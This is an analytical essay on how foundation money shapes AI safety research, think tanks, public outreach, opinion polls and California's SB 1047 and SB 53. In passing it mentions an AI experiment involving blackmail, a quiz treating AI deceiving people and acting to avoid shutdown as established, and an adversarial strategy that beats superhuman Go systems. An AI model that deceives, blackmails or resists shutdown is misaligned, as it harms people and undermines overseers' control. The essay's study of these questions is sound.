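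This answer works less well for expert advice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose staff testify to Congress about AI, has received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants, and Politico described it as almost entirely dependent on that funder. The centre says it chooses its own research and conclusions. But industry advertising doesn't give senators a second research centre to consult, and the companies' own experts aren't neutral.

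Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent specialists, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress could help make them unnecessary for little money, since Horizon's entire first group of fellows cost less than $3 million.

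## Does foundation money change what university groups study?

A foundation that pays for a university group's doctoral students and computers may have some say in what the group studies, even if nobody tells the professor what to conclude. Universities should still be harder to steer than a campaign group like the NAACP, because a tenured professor can turn down the money and keep her job. But she can't pay her students out of her own salary.

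### Five explanations for the same pattern

After a foundation starts funding AI safety research, its grantees may publish far more on the subject than other computer scientists because the foundation picked people who already worked on it, which is known as selection. In that case, the share of their papers about safety would be about the same before and after the grants. The grants could still be worthwhile, since they might let these researchers do more of this work, but they would not have changed what anyone studied.

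The foundation may instead have paid other researchers to switch topics. If so, those researchers would have written about something else before the award and changed soon after it, while similar applicants whom the foundation rejected would mostly have kept their old topics.

The funding may also have brought in students. The professor's own interests could then stay much the same while her students entered the field and kept publishing about safety after leaving her group. A study of professors alone would miss these students.

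Foundations can also define research questions through the wording of their calls for proposals. If a foundation asks for tests of dangerous AI abilities, researchers will propose them. This change would begin once the call was published, before the foundation paid anyone, and it would appear in rejected proposals as well as successful ones.

A foundation can also end a line of research by withdrawing its funding. University groups would publish fewer papers on the topic after the last grant ended, especially if they had no other funder.

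Grantees may write about what a foundation cares about because the grant changed their work, or because people already interested in those topics were more likely to get grants. These explanations are easy to confuse. Comparing each person's papers before and after the grant helps, but it doesn't fully separate them. A professor whose interest in safety is already growing is more likely to apply, and she would probably have written more about it the next year anyway. Interest may also be growing across the whole field, as it did after the release of ChatGPT. To measure the grant's influence, a researcher has to estimate what the same people would have done without the money.

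Researchers can also change their vocabulary without changing what they study. Someone who studies why a camera system fails in fog can call the same experiments robotics or AI safety. Software that counts keywords would record this relabelling as a change of subject. Open Philanthropy worried about such relabelling after the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research programme.

### A laboratory with six students

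The names and numbers in this example are invented. Professor Lee has six doctoral students. Five work on robot vision and one, Anna, works on AI safety. A foundation gives Lee $600,000 over two years to pay for three students in AI safety. Lee puts Anna on the grant and persuades Ben to switch from robot vision. One of the vision students has just graduated, and Lee gives the open place to Chloe, who starts on safety.

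| | Before the grant | During the grant | A year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Anna | Anna, Ben, Chloe | Chloe |
| Robot vision | Ben and four others | Three others | Ben, three others and a new student |
| Students on AI safety | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The foundation can report that it supports three safety students at $200,000 each, but Anna was already working on safety, so the group gained only two safety students, at $300,000 each. When the money runs out, Anna graduates and Lee replaces her with a vision student, because a robotics company will pay for one. Ben goes back to robot vision. Chloe is halfway through her thesis, so she finishes it while working as a teaching assistant.

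The effect of the $600,000 grant depends largely on what Chloe would have done without it. She may spend the next 30 years on AI safety, though a comparison of the group's topics before the grant and a year after it would show no change. If she would otherwise have studied robot vision, the grant has added a whole career of safety research. If she would have joined a safety group at another university, it has added very little beyond Ben's two years and perhaps some extra time for Anna.

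### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether money changes what scientists study comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists propose their own topics for many NIH grants, but the agency also holds competitions on narrow subjects, such as treatment for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The competitions Myers studied typically had budgets of $2–3 million.

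He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. This comes close to an experiment, since luck played a large part in who won. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the competition had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it would take to get scientists to change direction, and he explains his reasoning for general readers in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). For each competition, he knew how much money was available, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists ignore a large sum for an unfamiliar topic but compete for a small one close to their own work, they must need a lot of money to switch. He concluded that a scientist would need to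 expect about $4 million to change her research by 30%, measured by how far a new project differs from her earlier ones. That is more than a typical competition gave to all its winners combined.

If this is even roughly true of AI, most professors who answer a foundation's call for safety research were already doing similar work. Open Philanthropy's average technical safety grant in 2025 was less than $800,000, a fifth of Myers's figure. But it probably takes less money to get researchers to switch topics in AI. A biologist who switches may need new equipment and years of retraining, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often ask a different question about the same models.

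Targeted grants may still be good value. Myers found that more productive scientists tend to pursue them, and this may outweigh the cost of changing direction. A foundation that mostly attracts researchers already working in related areas could still do well by helping the best of them do more.

But a grant may not increase the amount of research much. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared successful and unsuccessful NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000, including those who narrowly won or lost. A grant led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 20% for postdoctoral fellows and 7% for holders of standard research grants. Good scientists who lose one competition can often find money elsewhere, which would explain the small effect. For most of the past decade, AI safety researchers had few other funders,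 so each grant probably made more difference to them.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private philanthropy that funds people rather than projects and lets them change direction. Its support lasts longer than a normal NIH grant, which has more specific aims and stops at once if the agency does not renew it. According to MIT News, the economists took 73 life scientists who won the institute's support between 1993 and 1995 and tracked their work through 2006. They compared these scientists with 393 who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held an NIH award for highly promising projects.

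The institute's scientists produced the most highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their keywords suggested that they were exploring new subjects. So money can change what scientists study even when the funder doesn't choose the topic. A foundation that knows which questions it wants answered may not like what scientists choose to study, but one that is unsure which safety research will matter has good reason to let them choose.

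Nintil, a blog that examines research on science policy, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether it would hold outside a small elite. The institute also looks for scientists who are about to do something original, and its judges may have seen signs of this that the economists could not measure. Selection could therefore explain part of the difference, even though the economists took care to compare similar scientists.

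### How the Rockefeller Foundation backed molecular biology

These studies follow individual scientists for a few years, but a foundation may have a larger effect if it supports a field for decades. The historian Robert Kohler describes the best-known attempt in *Partners in Science* (1991). In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural science programme. Weaver thought biology needed the methods of physics and chemistry. He paid for X-ray studies of large molecules and for instruments such as the ultracentrifuge, which separates molecules by spinning them very fast, and he supported some laboratories for many years. In 1938 he called this work "molecular biology", a term few people had heard before.

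At least one eminent scientist changed his subject partly because of this money. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had made his name by working out the structure of minerals and other simple crystals. Weaver told him the foundation was more interested in the molecules of living things, and Pauling turned to haemoglobin and later to other proteins. He kept studying them long after the first grant. But he could use many of the methods he already knew, so the change was easier than it might seem, as Myers's results would suggest.

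In Kohler's account, Weaver travelled, talked to scientists and negotiated projects that suited both sides rather than giving orders, so it is often hard to say who had an idea first. Another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, has argued that the foundation gets too much credit, partly because it declined to fund an ambitious institute that a group of Cambridge biologists proposed. Biology would probably have become more molecular without Weaver, though perhaps more slowly and in different laboratories.

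An AI safety funder who hopes to repeat Weaver's success faces much stronger competition. Governments paid for little academic research in the 1930s, so a biologist who disliked Weaver's plans had few other sources of funding. A machine-learning professor today can apply to government agencies or companies, and her students can leave for jobs that pay several times as much as the university does.

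### A centre built around Stuart Russell

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a good place to look for these effects in AI because it began with one large grant. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes the grant as the centre's primary funding.

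Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he was already committed to AI safety, so the grant did not convert him. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and Conn calls him an "increasingly strong advocate" of safety research in the years before the centre opened. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* says he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic the funder knew of.

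Open Philanthropy hoped instead to affect the people around Russell. It expected a centre to make AI risk easier for newcomers to learn about, let researchers who already cared about it spend more time on it, and give it a secure place within computer science. Russell probably would not have announced such a centre without a large new grant, so Open Philanthropy can fairly claim some credit for it.

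It is less clear whether the seven other professors who joined at the start changed direction. One of the planned topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by watching what they do. Russell and Pieter Abbeel, one of the seven, had both published on it more than a decade earlier. Another of the seven, Anca Dragan, runs a Berkeley laboratory that studies how AI agents can work with and around people. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records that Open Philanthropy separately gave the laboratory $775,000 in February 2025. That money supported a subject the laboratory already studied.

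CHAI's students are better evidence of influence. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) counts 32 papers by student researchers between May 2022 and April 2023. Four students finished their doctorates that year. Adam Gleave went to the safety research group FAR.AI, Michael Dennis to DeepMind, Paria Rashidinejad to a postdoc at Berkeley and Andrea Bajcsy to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon. Only Gleave joined an organisation devoted to AI safety, though the others could continue such work in their new jobs. Nobody knows how many of them would have studied something similar at Berkeley without the centre.

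Gleave and Russell also worked on a CHAI project that found a simple strategy for beating AI systems that play the board game Go better than any human. The strategy would not fool a human player. The result showed that a system can seem very capable and still have a weakness that ordinary testing misses. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had feared a similar problem with advanced AI.

The centre's full publication list is a much less useful measure of what the grant changed. It includes papers on robustness and on learning what people want, but also work by affiliates and fellows on legal markets, the prisoner's dilemma and the diagnosis of hepatitis B. A funder who counted every paper would take credit for research that has little to do with AI safety and would probably have happened anyway.

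CHAI also stayed dependent on its first donor. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs in November 2019. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for five years, with a grant it now puts at $11,955,246, to expand research and student training. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists CHAI's funding by June 2022 as over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of that total. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, six years after it opened.

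If one funder supplies most of a centre's budget, outsiders can't tell until that funding ends whether its researchers would keep studying the subject without it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year within two years and have a reasonably good reputation. That was a sensible test of whether the centre would survive, but CHAI could have passed it even if none of its researchers had changed what they studied.

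### The think tank Open Philanthropy helped to start

Open Philanthropy funded the launch of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rather than selecting an existing research group. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) describes the initial grant of $55 million over five years. Two later grants of $8 million and $38.9 million brought the total to about $102 million. By the time of the last grant, CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports. Many of its analysts might have studied China's technology or American chip policy elsewhere, but Georgetown is unlikely to have gathered so many of them without this money.

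The later grants gave CSET general support, but Open Philanthropy said the $38.9 million was "particularly" for work on security and AI. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy had expressed much the same preference with the $8 million. Such preferences are not binding, but a director who hopes for another grant has reason to take them seriously.

It can be hard to tell who chose a grant's research questions. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a two-year grant for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, and lists four subjects, including AI in offensive and defensive operations and the risk of accidents. Hewlett may have asked for these subjects, but foundations often copy such descriptions from the applicant's proposal. Only the earlier drafts and letters would show whether Hewlett changed CSET's plans.

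CSET may soon offer evidence about what happens when a main funder leaves. Open Philanthropy's support was meant to last through 2025, but CSET (2026) lists neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving among that year's donors. CSET doesn't explain why, and the reason could be the timing of payments. Google.org and an individual donor, Craig Falls, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt and Hewlett each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple and Nvidia gave smaller amounts.

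CSET has shown little sign so far of moving away from the interests of its old funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it studied biotechnology, the American workforce and the Chinese military's purchases of AI, and it held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Its interim director, Helen Toner, plans to expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. This suggests that CSET did not study advanced AI only to please Open Philanthropy. But these plans date from the first months after the funding change, and CSET may still hope that Open Philanthropy will fund it again.

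### What the calls ask for

Open Philanthropy has tried to shape research questions most openly through its requests for proposals. One sought benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI agents based on language models. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says that it spent roughly $25 million on such projects. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the tests.

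An outside count suggests that this call shifted the funder's spending toward evaluations and benchmarks. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the grants on Open Philanthropy's public list by topic, leaving out policy grants. Of the $28 million in technical safety grants listed for 2024, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly because of the call. The rest was divided among interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other approaches. Excluding evaluations, funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The post expresses concern that evaluation research would reveal when AI had become dangerous without stopping anyone from building it.

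This count is rough, because the writer sorted most grants by their titles and admitted there were mistakes. Coefficient Giving has since reported that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and field-building, six times the amount in the count. The categories differ, and the public list was probably incomplete when the writer downloaded it. If the $25 million for benchmarks was all the funder spent on evaluations, it came to only about 15% of that wider total. The share for technical research alone was presumably higher, but the published figures don't show by how much.

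The 68% figure also describes an earlier period. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research listed 21 areas and planned to spend about $40 million, which gave applicants far more choice than a call for benchmarks. Some of its university grants that spring were unrelated to benchmarks. Christopher Potts at Stanford received $743,500 to study how AI systems work internally, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. Two Carnegie Mellon professors received $584,108 to study how to make AI systems reliably lose particular knowledge, according to the wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*.

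Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for 2025 or 2026. A few very large grants would now dominate the result. In 2026, Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million for alignment research, nearly six times the 2024 total.

None of these totals shows whether a call changed what university researchers studied. Open Philanthropy gave Kevin Jablonka's group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena about $829,000 over two years to build a benchmark that will test whether AI agents can work out the structure of organic molecules. The group is a chemistry laboratory from outside AI safety, but Jablonka had already tested language models on chemistry problems, so the call may only have affected which test he built next. Such a small change costs little to bring about and may be all the funder needs.

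A funding call can have more effect on people who haven't chosen a subject yet. Myers's $4 million is what it costs to move a researcher away from her existing work, and a new doctoral student has hardly any. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* names several training programmes that bring in such people, including MATS, and lists interpretability, evaluations and loss of control among the areas to which their graduates have contributed. These areas are also priorities for the funder, which could mean that the programmes pass on its agenda or that they attract applicants who already share it.

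In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how newcomers might absorb the agenda. They argue that online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice from a careers group in the same movement and enter a prize competition before she ever applies for a grant. By then she has learned which questions the community considers important, so a funder doesn't need to tell her.

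Ahmed and her colleagues' account fits what is known about the field's small number of donors, and it explains how a shared outlook can spread without anyone being pressured. But every academic subject teaches newcomers which problems matter, often through prizes and summer schools. The study did not compare these students with similar ones who never met the community, so it can't show how many would otherwise have chosen different topics.

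### Companies pay for academics too

Companies also fund university AI research, and they have much more to spend than foundations. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research partly to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. They looked at AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from these technology companies.

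This shows how common such ties are but not what effect they have. A company that sells AI will tend to support professors who already study the methods it uses, so selection is as much of a problem here as at Berkeley. The comparison with tobacco also relies on evidence that is scarce for AI. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, some of which showed what the companies had hoped to gain from the research they paid for. Researchers have no similar archive for technology companies.

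Companies influence academics more than foundations do, through jobs and equipment. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. By 2021, companies were also building almost all the largest AI models. A professor who wants to study the inner workings of such a model may need a company's permission, even if a foundation funds the research. A foundation can also spend five years funding a student's training, only for the student to take a job at a company after graduating.

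Company and foundation money also make different kinds of research awkward. A professor who wants to show that a company's product discriminates against women would be unwise to depend on that company. A professor who is sceptical about catastrophic risk would find Coefficient harder to rely on than a company. Universities have some protection as long as professors can switch between these funders, or turn to a government agency when neither will pay.

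### How to find out

A funder could answer much of the question with records it may already have. Suppose a panel scores 300 applications and the funder has enough money for the top 40. Proposals just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so if the applicants who narrowly won later study AI safety much more than those who narrowly missed, the grant is probably the reason. Jacob and Lefgren used this method to estimate how grants affect the number of papers researchers publish. A researcher could use it to study topics by asking experts to classify each applicant's later papers without telling them who won grants.

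The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition had only 37 winners, which limits what we can learn by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. It would otherwise be a natural place to start, since a panel chose the winners and all the applicants have had more than ten years to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 20 narrow winners still work on AI safety, compared with 6 of 20 narrow losers. Even a gap that large, 50% against 30%, could easily be chance. With 100 people in each group, the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

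Coefficient's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so it could assemble a large enough group within a few years. But its investigators don't usually rank applicants on a common scale, so there is no funding cutoff to study. They could instead set aside the proposals they find hardest to decide on and choose among them by lottery, as the British Academy has done for some small research grants. The lottery would apply only where staff can't tell which project is more promising, so even a funder who expects transformative AI soon and hates to leave a promising project to chance would lose little by using it.

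The study would have to run for at least six or seven years, because the effects Myers found had faded after five. It should also follow the students each applicant trained, or it would miss people like Chloe.

To measure the effect of a call's wording, a funder could list 30 topics it would be happy to support, choose 15 at random for the published call, and see whether research on those 15 grew faster than research on the rest. Comparing winning and losing applicants would not reveal this effect, because the losers read the same call and may have changed their plans to suit it. That comparison would also reveal little about a grant like the one to Resolution, which no applicant narrowly missed. For grants of that size, outsiders will mostly have to watch what the researchers do when the money stops.

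## Does funded outreach change public opinion and policy?

Foundations have more trouble measuring the effects of outreach (work to inform or persuade people outside the field) than those of research, where they can at least count papers and graduates. A film may reach millions of people, persuade some of them, and lead a few to care about AI more than about other problems. Legislators may then change the law. A campaign can succeed at any of these steps and still fail at the next.

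### From a view to a vote

Funders can buy reach more easily than changes in opinion or policy. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

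View counts are poor evidence that a video changed people's beliefs. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Since the sponsor didn't convince Green, it can't assume the episode convinced his audience. Another creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an AI experiment. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got 10 million views, though the new title didn't help viewers understand the experiment any better.

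A small campaign aimed at one legislature may achieve more than a video with a huge audience. Suppose the 1.8 million views all came from different American adults, one in 100 viewers changed their mind, and one in 20 of those wrote to their member of Congress. At these invented rates, Congress would get 900 letters, or about two for each of the 435 House districts, which is too few to be noticed. If all 900 people lived in California and wrote to their state senators instead, each of the 40 senators would get more than 20 letters.

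### What Americans think about AI

Independent polls have found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the autumn, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation, that it was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

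These two polls can't show whether opinion changed over the summer, even though their figures are almost identical, because they offered different answers. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow", which leaves almost nobody undecided. Among people who expressed an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's February poll and 65% in AP-NORC's autumn poll. The lower share doesn't mean concern fell, because undecided people who have to choose may well pick "about right".

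In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* in The Brighter Side of News.

Campaigners commission their own polls. FLI hired the firm Bryson Gillette, whose *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) appeared alongside FLI's statement on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

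| Reported by | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly |
| Labow | US adults, autumn 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Brighter Side of News | US adults, 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about enough to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
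| Bryson Gillette for FLI | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once proved safe |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI | The same people | Do you support an immediate pause until advanced AI is proved safe? | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% yes |

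*The questions are paraphrased.*

FLI's best-known figure, 64%, combines two opinions. About 34% of respondents would wait until superhuman AI is proved safe and controllable, and 30% would never allow it. Hardin's press release and Fortune's report, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), both described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for proof, which understates the public's opposition. The difference matters because FLI's statement would let the prohibition end, and almost half of the 64% say they don't want it to.

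Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a lot to read first. The description of superhuman AI mentioned enormous benefits and "extreme risks", and said many researchers expect a rapid transition to it once AI can match experts. Respondents then rated reasons for and against developing it, including human extinction. This was reasonable, since many people have never thought about the subject and the reasons included benefits too, but the result is better evidence of what Americans think after a short briefing than of what they already believed.

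The same applies to FLI's finding that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 72% wanted to wait before building superhuman AI or never build it, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the quiz treated "AI can deceive people" and "AI can act to avoid being shut down" as correct answers, so it partly measured who had already heard the warnings.

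When FLI launched the statement, Max Tegmark said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got this number by subtracting from 100% the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The remaining 95% includes about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and 16% whom the pollster classed as ambiguous. Most Americans probably oppose a race, but the poll doesn't show opposition close to 95%.

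The 86% support for an off switch is also less impressive than it looks, because respondents didn't have to give anything up to support it. The AI Policy Institute learned more by making voters choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative it offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is consistent with FLI's result, since a person can want better chatbots and still never want a superintelligence.

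### How extinction can come last

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that marketing specialists set up to work on AI risk, tested which warnings would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

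This is consistent with FLI's 64%, because Seismic's method always puts one of the six themes last, even if people find all of them persuasive. Someone may want proof that a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, but worry much more about their job. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the shares in Seismic's own research who worry about jobs (57%) and relationships (60%). Many people therefore believe in the danger, but other concerns would get them to sign a petition.

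AI as a whole also ranks low among public concerns. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), and respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In the United States, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that an estimated 70% of adults wanted a regulator for AI like the one for food and drugs, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life. Politicians who ignore the demand for a regulator won't lose many votes if most of its supporters care more about other issues.

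Search data show the same pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite FLI's pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search volume doesn't directly measure concern, but it is one of the few measures here of what people did without being prompted by a pollster.

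Seismic concludes that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, but its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence that extinction is a poor slogan. It tested only three messages per theme, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. Respondents also only chose the message most likely to make them act. Seismic didn't check whether they acted, so a message can do well in the test and still lead few people to write to legislators. In its focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

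### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many researchers who work on AI's present harms fear that attention to existential risk will crowd out attention to those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

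Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI catastrophes, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

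The catastrophe headlines slightly changed people's views. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce ratings for immediate harms on this measure, and those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first study. In every group, people still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

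In the second study, one result went the other way. People who read about catastrophes thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The larger third study found no such effect, so the drop was probably chance, though critics of AI safety can fairly mention it.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. They could rate both dangers as serious, because a higher rating for one did not require a lower rating for the other, whereas a legislature with limited time and a foundation with limited money have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in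 individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also don't address the fear that Congress would take up AI only once and use that chance on distant risks.

Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into opposing camps has polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or resist it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If she is right, extinction campaigns could hurt work on discrimination even if they don't distract voters from it.

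### Do radical demands hurt moderate groups?

A group that asks for a ban might make a group that asks for safety tests look reasonable, or it might make both look extreme. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this with 2,772 people. The experiments were about animal rights and climate change, not AI.

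In the climate experiment, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Participants also read either that it held peaceful marches or that it damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

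In the climate study, radical methods raised support for the moderate group from about 69 to 73 on the study's scale. Radical demands made no real difference, and support averaged about 71 either way. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result, except that radical demands made people identify slightly more with the moderates. But radical demands reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights study, that group's average support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it called for an end to all use of animals.

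FLI makes a bold demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, but uses ordinary methods such as letters and advertisements. If AI resembles these other causes, the demand neither helps nor hurts groups that want something milder, and any harm falls on FLI itself. That harm may be small, because whether a demand is radical depends on how people see it, and FLI's own poll suggests that many don't see this one as radical.

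There are two reasons not to rely too much on this result. Participants read about the groups one after the other, which makes a contrast between them more likely. And nobody in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who succeed in doing so could reverse the effect. David Sacks groups research institutes and campaigners together in this way, as one "Doomer Industrial Complex".

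Violence makes it easier for opponents to blame the whole movement. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" in general. An account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is weak evidence against a whole movement. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme methods, including inflammatory rhetoric, reduced support for the cause itself. Groups that want stricter AI rules therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn such attacks quickly.

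### Two California bills

California has tried twice to regulate the most advanced AI models. Many of the same people backed both bills, but only one became law, so comparing the two is a useful way to judge what donors' money can do.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over serious harm. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Economic Security Project's lobbying arm sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund fund Encode, and Open Philanthropy had given several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation.

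OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

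In surveys that the bill's supporters commissioned, more than three-quarters of respondents were in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favour and 46% against. A governor who sees such different results can reasonably conclude that most voters have no firm opinion.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the first bill's requirement that developers be able to shut models down and its liability for catastrophic harm. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California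 group sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

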